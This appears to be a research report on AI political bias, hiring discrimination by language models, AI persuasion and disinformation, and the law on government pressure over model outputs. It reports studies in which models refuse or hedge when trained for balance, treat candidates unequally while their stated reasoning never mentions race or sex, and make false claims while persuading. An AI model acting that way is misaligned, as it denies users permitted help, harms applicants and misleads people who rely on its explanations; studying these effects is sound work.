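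The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the left-leaning statements were simply more accurate. The truth-trained models preferred the left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and several times more strongly than on climate change. On taxes and the death penalty they preferred the conservative statements. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the statements, made the liberal ones more persuasive. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment directly, and a reward model is only one part of a chatbot's training.

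If the finding holds up, a company could train its model to be accurate, with no political aim, and still push it to the left. Testing for false output could have the same side effect. The critics would then be right about the leftward shift even if every tester were fair.

### The effect of safety rules

Safety rules could add to the slant more directly, for instance if a hate speech policy covers some mainstream conservative opinions. None of these experiments isolates that effect, because post-training teaches a model to be helpful, truthful and safe at the same time. A large AI company could easily run a cleaner experiment by post-training two copies of one base model, leaving the examples about bias and disinformation out of one copy's training, and giving both copies the same paired requests.

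*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a harmless and honest model has to lean left, because avoiding harm, treating people fairly and respecting evidence are progressive commitments. Critics could cite this as an admission that alignment training causes bias. But the argument assumes a progressive idea of harm. Opponents of abortion also want to prevent harm, and a developer who shared their view of it would train a very different model.

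The consistency training that reduced refusals also made a model's answers more balanced. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 500 prompts for each of their two measures. Its score for consistent rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model they tested. When the researchers rewarded only balanced rhetoric, the model tended to hedge and refuse, so they rewarded useful answers too.

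### Neutrality when the parties disagree about facts

All these methods need some idea of what an unbiased model would do, and Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Treating both sides equally is a reasonable standard for disputes about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, but it works badly for disputes about what happened.

Suppose a tester asks for the best case that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and then for the best case that Donald Trump did. An honest model can cite certified results, recounts and court rulings for Biden but nothing comparable for Trump. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two answers offer similarly strong evidence, so the honest model could score lower on even-handedness, while a model that invented evidence for Trump might pass.

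Both companies try to avoid this by requiring balance only on some questions. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and conservatives who remember Facebook's ban on claims that the coronavirus was man-made have reason to distrust that decision.

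On climate change, most of the systems in Timoneda's experiment kept the same position whatever the user's politics, while Grok did the most to accommodate sceptics. Grok did better than the others if neutrality means respecting the user's view, but worse if it means fidelity to the evidence. Hall, one of the researchers behind the Stanford ratings, complains in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration demanded AI free of ideological bias without explaining how to define or measure it.

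Developers could at least score questions about values separately from questions about facts, judging the first by equal treatment and the second by accuracy, and publish which topics they put in each group. Conservatives and liberals would still argue over the list, but they could see how the company had classified each topic.

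## Does bias in AI models harm people?

Many controlled experiments have shown that AI models often treat people differently because of their race, sex, disability or dialect. There is less evidence of harm to actual people, partly because rejected applicants rarely learn what software did with their applications. The bias can also favour different groups. Several recent models favour women and Black applicants over equally qualified men and White applicants, which is close to what many conservatives suspect.

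Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser and Trump supporter, said in the October 2024 Wired article by Geller that there had not been "massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Whether he was right depends on what counts as discrimination. An AI system can influence decisions, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or extra medical care, and the people who lose out may never see its output. A chatbot can also give users demeaning or stereotyped answers.

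The censorship charge applies mainly to the text a model writes for users. A company that stops its model from writing a crude joke about an ethnic group withholds something lawful that a user asked for, whereas stopping it from scoring Black job applicants lower withholds no opinion from anyone. NIST's term "harmful bias" covers both the joke and the scoring, so defenders of the tests can cite hiring studies while critics cite refused jokes.

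### Experiments on hiring

Researchers usually test for hiring bias with matched résumés, identical except for a name or another sign of race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview candidates, and tried four instructions against discrimination. The instructions worked in a bare version of the test. The researchers then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, consistently in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

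Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference. They also read Claude's reasoning about 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or sex had reversed its decision. The reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer who relied on the model's explanations would not have noticed the bias. However, the test left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screening system would normally have.

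A larger experiment used real job postings. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates with distinctively Black or White names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected White candidates for callbacks 2.12 percentage points more often. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same gap, 2.1 points, among human employers in a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and most of the newer models also favoured women. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

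Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, and earlier work doesn't fully fit the pattern. Gao's team found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, but on JobFair, a 2024 benchmark, it was biased against men in every industry tested, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026).

Post-training seems to be one source of the newer preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each candidate's race, sex and any disability. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. A comparison of ten base models with their post-trained versions found that post-training increased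 the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates.

These results support conservatives who think that companies have trained their models to favour certain groups, though they don't show that developers intended it. The base models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, and post-training increased that weight several times over. Some of the change may therefore come from models learning to use everything in an application. Human employers are biased as well. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than others.

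A model that prefers women at the interview stage may still recommend lower pay for them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for men. Keita and colleagues also found that five models, most of them older, estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for men. Their résumés differed in wording as well as names, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When they held the wording constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

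The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how AI models score candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models with downloadable weights gave women lower scores when the advertisement used assertive, stereotypically masculine language. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

Helberg was speaking before most of this work appeared, but some evidence already existed. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had found that résumé-screening models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases, according to *BiasLab* (2026). Those models were document-matching programs, not chatbots. It is now hard to claim that evidence of unequal treatment is lacking. A sceptic can still fairly say that the studies differ on who is disadvantaged, and that the answer changes with the model, the prompt and the stage of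 hiring.

### Do people copy a biased recommendation?

Employers often respond to such findings by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection that gives. In the study, 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The leading candidates had similar qualifications, and their names and club memberships suggested their race. Some participants saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had skewed these towards White or non-White candidates to varying degrees.

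Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people did too, choosing its candidates up to 90% of the time, whichever group it was. People with hiring experience were no more resistant. Even participants who thought poorly of the recommendations sometimes followed them.

The experiment probably overstates the effect in a real office. Participants had four minutes per decision and nothing at stake, and they gave up little by following the advice because the candidates were so similar. But recruiters with hundreds of applications are also short of time, and a human reviewer who sees only the applicants at the top of a ranked list can't reconsider those at the bottom.

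### Real cases

Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool in 2018 after discovering that it was filtering out women's applications, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The company found the problem by examining its own system, as defenders of bias testing want companies to do.

The most important hiring case now in court is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruiting software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs say suggests no person read the applications. Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Judge Rita Lin threw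 out the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let him pursue the claim that its tools disproportionately harmed protected groups.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. Mobley had met the standard for this, which *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) called a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for a wider class action on September 14, 2026. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and also asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

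Workday's latest filings show how hard such harm is to prove. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the age group, because each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation, and that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that used the features as from nearly 500 that did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The last comparison is weaker than it sounds, since it relies on declarations by people who joined the suit because employers had rejected them.

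The plaintiffs also point out that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race to the software. Karvonen and Marks tested affiliations with Morehouse, and the models they used favoured the candidates who had them. Workday's tools are different systems, so the result doesn't settle anything about Mobley, but it shows why a court needs tests of the actual product instead of general findings about AI.

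Health care offers better evidence of harm. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated each patient's need by predicting their future medical costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White one to get the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from about 18% to 47%. The software was a conventional prediction program, not a chatbot, but hospitals used it widely.

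### Stereotypes in what models write

Evidence about demeaning text differs because researchers mostly measure what a model writes or how it rates people, and seldom how that affects anyone. A 2024 study in Nature by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared models' responses to tweets in African American English and in standard English. The models associated African American English with traits such as "lazy" and "dirty" and suggested less prestigious jobs for its speakers, although the prompts did not state the writers' race. Training on human feedback did little to remove the prejudice.

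Newer models still show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English. The models rated that version more negatively, and the gap grew when they rated both versions together, as a program ranking applicants might. Naming the dialect widened the gap further. Training Llama further to give both versions the same score reduced the bias on some traits when it rated tweets separately, but worked less consistently when it compared them.

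Part of the gap could come from how the texts were written. Paid workers translated spontaneous tweets into standard English, and a careful paraphrase may well seem more "sophisticated" than the original in any dialect. This explanation is less convincing for the gap in laziness.

A low rating harms no one if it stays inside a research exercise, but it could harm an applicant if an employer used the model to judge cover letters. Correcting the rating in that case has little to do with censorship, since the applicant never asked for a stereotype and the company withholds no opinion from anyone. The critics have a better case when a user asks for offensive material, such as an ethnic joke. A developer can refuse that request as a matter of taste, but the hiring studies are not evidence that the joke would hurt anyone.

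### Bias against any group

A matched-résumé test can find a preference in either direction. Some of the best evidence for conservatives who believe that AI companies favour women and minorities comes from Karvonen and Marks's experiment, a bias test much like those NIST recommends. A company that stopped running such tests would have no reliable way to learn that its model was turning away White men. It would also have no reliable way to detect political bias, such as the rise in refusals when a user's biography suggested a conservative.

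Testers can still be one-sided, for instance by treating a gap that hurts women as a failure and a gap that hurts men as progress. NIST's examples of harm, which concern women, minorities and disabled people, could encourage this. Gao and colleagues are more even-handed and say that neither the older bias nor its reversal is desirable.

Developers can fix such a bias without favoring any group. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns inside several models that distinguished Black from White candidates and men from women, then held those patterns at a neutral midpoint while the models ran. The gaps fell below 2.5 points. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the drop was small for most of them.

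### When equal results conflict with accuracy

Tests that use matched résumés compare people with the same qualifications, but other tests compare results across whole groups, whose qualifications may differ. The critics have a serious reply to the second kind, because pushing a system towards equal results for groups can make it less accurate and can mean treating two individuals differently because of their race or sex.

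American employment law already deals with group results through the concept of disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have done less harm. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally a warning sign. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination also covered unlawful differences in impact.

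Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 100 jobs. A test predicts performance equally well in both groups: 80% of high scorers would succeed in the job, against 40% of low scorers. In group A, 60 people score high, and in group B, 40 do. The employer could fill the jobs in several ways:

| Hiring rule | Hired from A | Hired from B | B's rate as a share of A's | Expected successes |
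|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire all the high scorers | 60 | 40 | 67% | 80 |
| Meet the four-fifths guideline | 55 | 45 | 82% | 78 |
| Hire equally from both groups | 50 | 50 | 100% | 76 |

If the employer hires equally from both groups, it gets four fewer successful workers. Ten high scorers from group A also lose their places to ten low scorers from group B, and the high scorers could reasonably call that discrimination. Congress shares some of that concern, and since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, by race or sex. The law doesn't require equal hiring either, because an employer can defend the results in the first row of the table if its test is properly job-related. But a company that fears a lawsuit might prefer not to have to defend them, and an AI model could learn to even out the results without anyone writing down a quota.

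Defenders sometimes deny that removing bias conflicts with accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposed a 2026 Federal Trade Commission proposal on AI accuracy, said that testing AI systems and removing bias makes them "more accurate, not less". That is true when a system measures the wrong thing, as the hospital software did. In the hiring example, if ten of group B's low scorers would really succeed 80% of the time and the employer could identify them, equal hiring would again produce 80 successes.

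According to Gao and colleagues, a 2022 study of credit markets by Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that machine-learning models predicted more accurately but widened the gaps between racial groups. A lender that insisted on narrowing those gaps might have to give up some of the gain in accuracy.

A difference in group results is therefore a reason for a developer to investigate, but it doesn't show what to change. To find out whether the score is unfair or the groups differ in the outcome it predicts, the developer needs to know how people in each group with the same score turned out. Employers have records of this for the people they hired, but almost never for the people they rejected.

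## How much harm does AI-generated disinformation do?

AI models can argue persuasively about politics, and they often get facts wrong when they do. There is much less evidence that AI-generated disinformation has changed many people's minds outside experiments. Labelling disinformation is a separate problem, because somebody has to decide what is false, and conservatives can name cases in which companies decided too soon. Evidence on one of these points doesn't settle the others, because a persuasive model does little damage if nobody reads what it writes, and companies can label claims wrongly even if disinformation does real harm.

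### Persuasion in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's position, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed with it at the start. About 40% of the effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o.

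The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The researchers then used another model to check 466,769 of the claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of the claims were wrong.

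However, the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more convincing. Training some models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by about five points and left their persuasiveness unchanged. Errors may simply accumulate as a model makes more claims. If so, a developer could remove many of the falsehoods without weakening the lawful argument around them.

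A second team, led by Hause Lin, tested persuasion about candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature by Vargiu and Nai (2025). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effects were larger among roughly 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American. They were largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, a subject on which presumably few of them had firm views.

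Lin's team told the chatbots to stick to the facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates still made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, across countries and models. Vargiu and Nai suspect an imbalance in the information stored in the models. The models could also have learned from right-leaning text that contained more errors, or the checkers could have been harder on conservative claims.

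Whatever the cause, a company that tested political answers for false claims would probably flag more answers written for conservatives. As with unequal results in hiring, no one could tell from the totals alone whether the test was unfair. But the errors also hurt conservatives, because a Republican who asks a chatbot for campaign arguments gets more of them than a Democrat does. Fixing the errors would give the Republican a better argument, unless the company simply made the model refuse the request.

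Later experiments tested models against skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and paid them to prepare. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

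In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots persuaded people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But the size of a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, so nobody can use a ten-point change in opinion to calculate how many votes would change.

### AI content in the 2024 and 2026 elections

AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation during the 2024 presidential election, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, though many people had expected it to disrupt the race. People who wanted to deceive voters mostly used older methods, such as staged pictures and real ones with false captions.

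Policy experts partly credited safeguards for the quiet election. PolitiFact reported that OpenAI had banned political campaigns from using its services and blocked images of real people, while Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads. If the experts are right, the quiet election is partly evidence for the restrictions. But campaigns also held back because they feared a hostile reaction from the press and public, and OpenAI's ban stopped a good deal of honest campaigning too.

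Campaigns were much less cautious in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. By October 11, 2026, it had counted 220 such ads and more than $137 million in spending on them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. The journalism institute Poynter later put the total at $187 million, with about 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

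These totals are probably too low. The project finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing, so it misses subtle uses of AI (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). Only 27% of the ads it had found by October carried a disclaimer, although 30 states require some form of disclosure (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

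Spending on AI ads is a poor measure of deception. The count includes ads that used AI for a shot of a handshake that would once have come from a stock library. It also includes an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showing an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico called the ads lies. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads can influence people who know they are fake and lead others to stop believing anything.

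Testing a chatbot for disinformation would do little about most of this. The sponsors are generally known, they choose the message themselves, and they need AI to generate video more than to write text. A company could block its video generator from depicting real candidates, but if the present pattern continued, even a neutral ban would inconvenience Republicans more than Democrats.

### The case that the alarm is overstated

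In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that a larger supply of falsehoods doesn't necessarily lead people to believe more of them. The internet already holds more misinformation than anyone could read, most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to look for it. Better-made fakes add little when a miscaptioned photograph is already enough to persuade people who want to believe a claim.

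Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan supported this argument by examining 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate speeches. They concluded that the deceptive uses could have been carried out cheaply without AI.

The persuasion experiments may also be a poor guide to everyday life. Researchers paid participants to talk about politics, and those in Lin's study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy conversations. The fear of propaganda tailored to each voter has especially weak support. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that personalised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

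The effect on the electorate depends heavily on reach. As a rough calculation, if a conversation with a chatbot moves someone 2.5 points on a 100-point scale and a third of that lasts, the lasting effect is about 0.8 points. If one voter in 20 has such a conversation, the average change across the electorate is 0.04 points. The other party can use chatbots too, which would cancel out part of that change.

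People can also learn to be wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning that models may give biased or selective information helped protect participants from being persuaded. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study of 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics when people had just read that it was biased against their party. A reputation for political bias therefore makes a chatbot less persuasive both when it spreads propaganda and when it corrects errors.

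The most direct evidence for the sceptics is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Secret persuasion over two months is close to what people fear most, and the small effect is a good reason to doubt that results from conversations with paid participants hold in daily life.

The sceptics have the better argument about national opinion. But a small average effect could still decide a very close race, and AI disinformation may reach more people now that hundreds of millions talk to chatbots every week. The sceptics' evidence also weakens one conservative complaint, because if persuasive chatbots barely change political views, a chatbot's left-leaning slant probably doesn't change them much either. Liberals who fear AI propaganda should take that slant more seriously.

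### Claims that companies suppressed too early

The conservative case against labelling claims as false relies on two episodes. One is Facebook's short-lived ban on claims that the coronavirus was man-made. The other began on October 14, 2020, when the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Twitter blocked links to the story, and Facebook limited its spread while it waited for fact-checkers to review it.

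Days later, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the story looked like a Russian information operation, but admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop was real, and news organisations later authenticated many of the emails. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has since said the company should not have restricted the story.

Twitter said it restricted the story under a rule against hacked material, not because it was false, and reversed the decision within two days. The authentic emails also did not prove everything that Republicans alleged about Joe Biden. Still, the episode is a good example of people treating an unverified suspicion of disinformation as a reason to restrict a true story three weeks before an election.

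In both cases the companies acted while the evidence was incomplete. Unlike a platform deciding whether to remove a post, a chatbot can explain what is known and how certain it is. A tester could mark down a model equally for calling the laboratory theory false and for calling it proven. The test would still involve political judgement, but it would penalise the mistake that conservatives complain about.

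Unequal enforcement can occur without bias. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that Twitter had suspended accounts using a pro-Trump hashtag 4.4 times as often as those using a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites' quality. A neutral rule could have produced much of the difference in suspensions, though the study does not prove that Twitter's rules were neutral.

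### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, which the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, makes its money by selling ratings of news sites to advertisers and technology companies. It scores each site out of 100 on practices such as correcting errors and separating news from opinion.

Since 2024 NewsGuard has also audited chatbots. Its analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and present each one in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. In August 2025 the ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of responses that corrected the claims also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both could rise because the share of prompts the chatbots did not answer fell from 31% to zero.

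The audits are better at finding failures than at ranking companies. Each chatbot receives only 30 prompts, so a single answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. A third of the prompts are written as a propagandist would write them, which makes the failure rate higher than most users would experience.

Conservatives complain mainly about NewsGuard's scores for news sites. The Media Research Center has repeatedly calculated that right-leaning outlets score about 25 points lower on average than left-leaning ones. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published criteria to every outlet and that some conservative outlets outscore well-known liberal ones. The average gap alone doesn't show whether NewsGuard is biased or the outlets follow different practices. The chatbot audits test individual claims, so an unfair score for an outlet would not invalidate them. But NewsGuard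 picks the claims, and a list made up mostly of right-wing falsehoods would make the audits lopsided even if every verdict were correct.

The dispute now involves the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In 2025 the commission demanded documents from NewsGuard during an inquiry into whether advertisers had colluded to boycott certain outlets. It also approved a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the merged company not steer advertising based on political viewpoint. After Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, objected that the condition was too weak, the commission extended it to cover steering based on ratings of accuracy and journalistic standards.

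NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. Techdirt's scathing *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) treats the ratings as opinions that the First Amendment protects. The FTC says its actions defend competition. By early October the case had reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

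### Narrower categories of falsehood

Developers can avoid many of these arguments by testing for deceptions that take little political judgement to identify, such as impersonation. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. A Republican could establish as easily as a Democrat that Biden had not recorded the message.

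False voting information is easy to check, because election offices publish the dates, places and rules. A tester can ask a chatbot how to vote in each state and compare its answers with the official ones. False voting information can also do harm without changing anyone's opinion. If 2,000 people try to vote a day late because of a false notice, they lose their votes, even if AI has little effect on the average voter.

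Covert foreign campaigns need a different method, because the text may be true or a matter of opinion, and the deception is about who is speaking. In August 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write about the American election, sometimes posing as conservatives and sometimes as progressives. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention. A red team could not have recognised the operation from a single request, so OpenAI had to look at how the accounts behaved. That is different from testing whether a model's answers repeat a foreign government's views, as federal officials have since done with Chinese models.

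Some cases are harder to judge. PolitiFact noted that another video showed Talarico reading aloud posts he really had written, although he never made the recording. Satire can also involve impersonation, and a clear label may be enough to stop it from deceiving anyone.

These categories would also miss the invented number of forged ballots in the earlier example of a post against mail voting. A developer could address that by testing whether a model makes up evidence, whichever side it argues for.

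## When does government testing of AI models become censorship in law?

Government testing probably becomes censorship in law when an official threatens punishment or promises leniency to make a company change its model's lawful answers. Advice alone is probably legal, even if companies find it hard to ignore. A company that tests and tunes its model for its own reasons is not censoring anyone in the legal sense, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

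Under the state action doctrine, the First Amendment restricts only the government, which includes Congress, the president, federal agencies and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states. A chatbot's refusal to write a post against mail voting may be unfair to the user, but if no official was involved in the refusal, the user has no constitutional complaint.

Critics such as Ted Cruz answer that a private choice made under threat is the government's choice. Courts accept this in principle, so an official who cannot ban a lawful opinion also cannot threaten a company into suppressing it. Judges disagree mainly about when an official's suggestion amounts to a threat.

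### When advice is really a threat

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent wholesalers lists of publications it called "objectionable" for readers under 18. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), one wholesaler received at least 35 notices. The notices typically asked for the wholesaler's cooperation, or thanked it in advance, and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The commission also sent its lists to the police, and an officer usually visited to ask what the wholesaler had done in response. The wholesaler stopped filling orders and collected unsold copies from shops "rather than face the possibility of some sort of a court action".

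Rhode Island argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Court agreed that the wholesaler could legally ignore the notices, but found that its compliance was not voluntary and ruled the whole practice unconstitutional. Four publishers had sued, rather than the wholesaler, and the Court allowed this partly because a wholesaler that loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. An AI company asked to soften its answers on one subject may also have little reason to sue.

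In 2024 the Court applied the rule to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had found that insurance promoted by the National Rifle Association (NRA) broke state law. The NRA alleged that she then met executives of Lloyd's of London and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Seven weeks later she sent insurers and banks letters titled "Guidance on Risk Management Relating to the NRA and Similar Gun Promotion Organizations", encouraging them to review their dealings with such groups.

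In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. A court must ask whether a government official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It considers what power the official had, what the official said and how the recipient reacted. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. But officials may still criticise opinions they dislike and try to persuade others to reject them.

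The NRA established the principle but won no damages from Vullo. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit gave her qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Federal officials are even harder to sue for damages, because the Supreme Court has never allowed such claims directly under the First Amendment. Harriet Hageman's bill would allow people to sue federal officials for damages in cases involving AI.

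### Why the social media plaintiffs lost

The Supreme Court did not rule on whether officials broke the law in the critics' favourite precedent, the pressure on social media companies during the pandemic. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued to stop dozens of officials and agencies from pressuring the platforms. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court ruled 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case.

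To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. These plaintiffs wanted protection against future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of a defendant. Past restrictions could help show that risk, but only with evidence that "a particular defendant pressured a particular platform to censor a particular topic" before the restriction.

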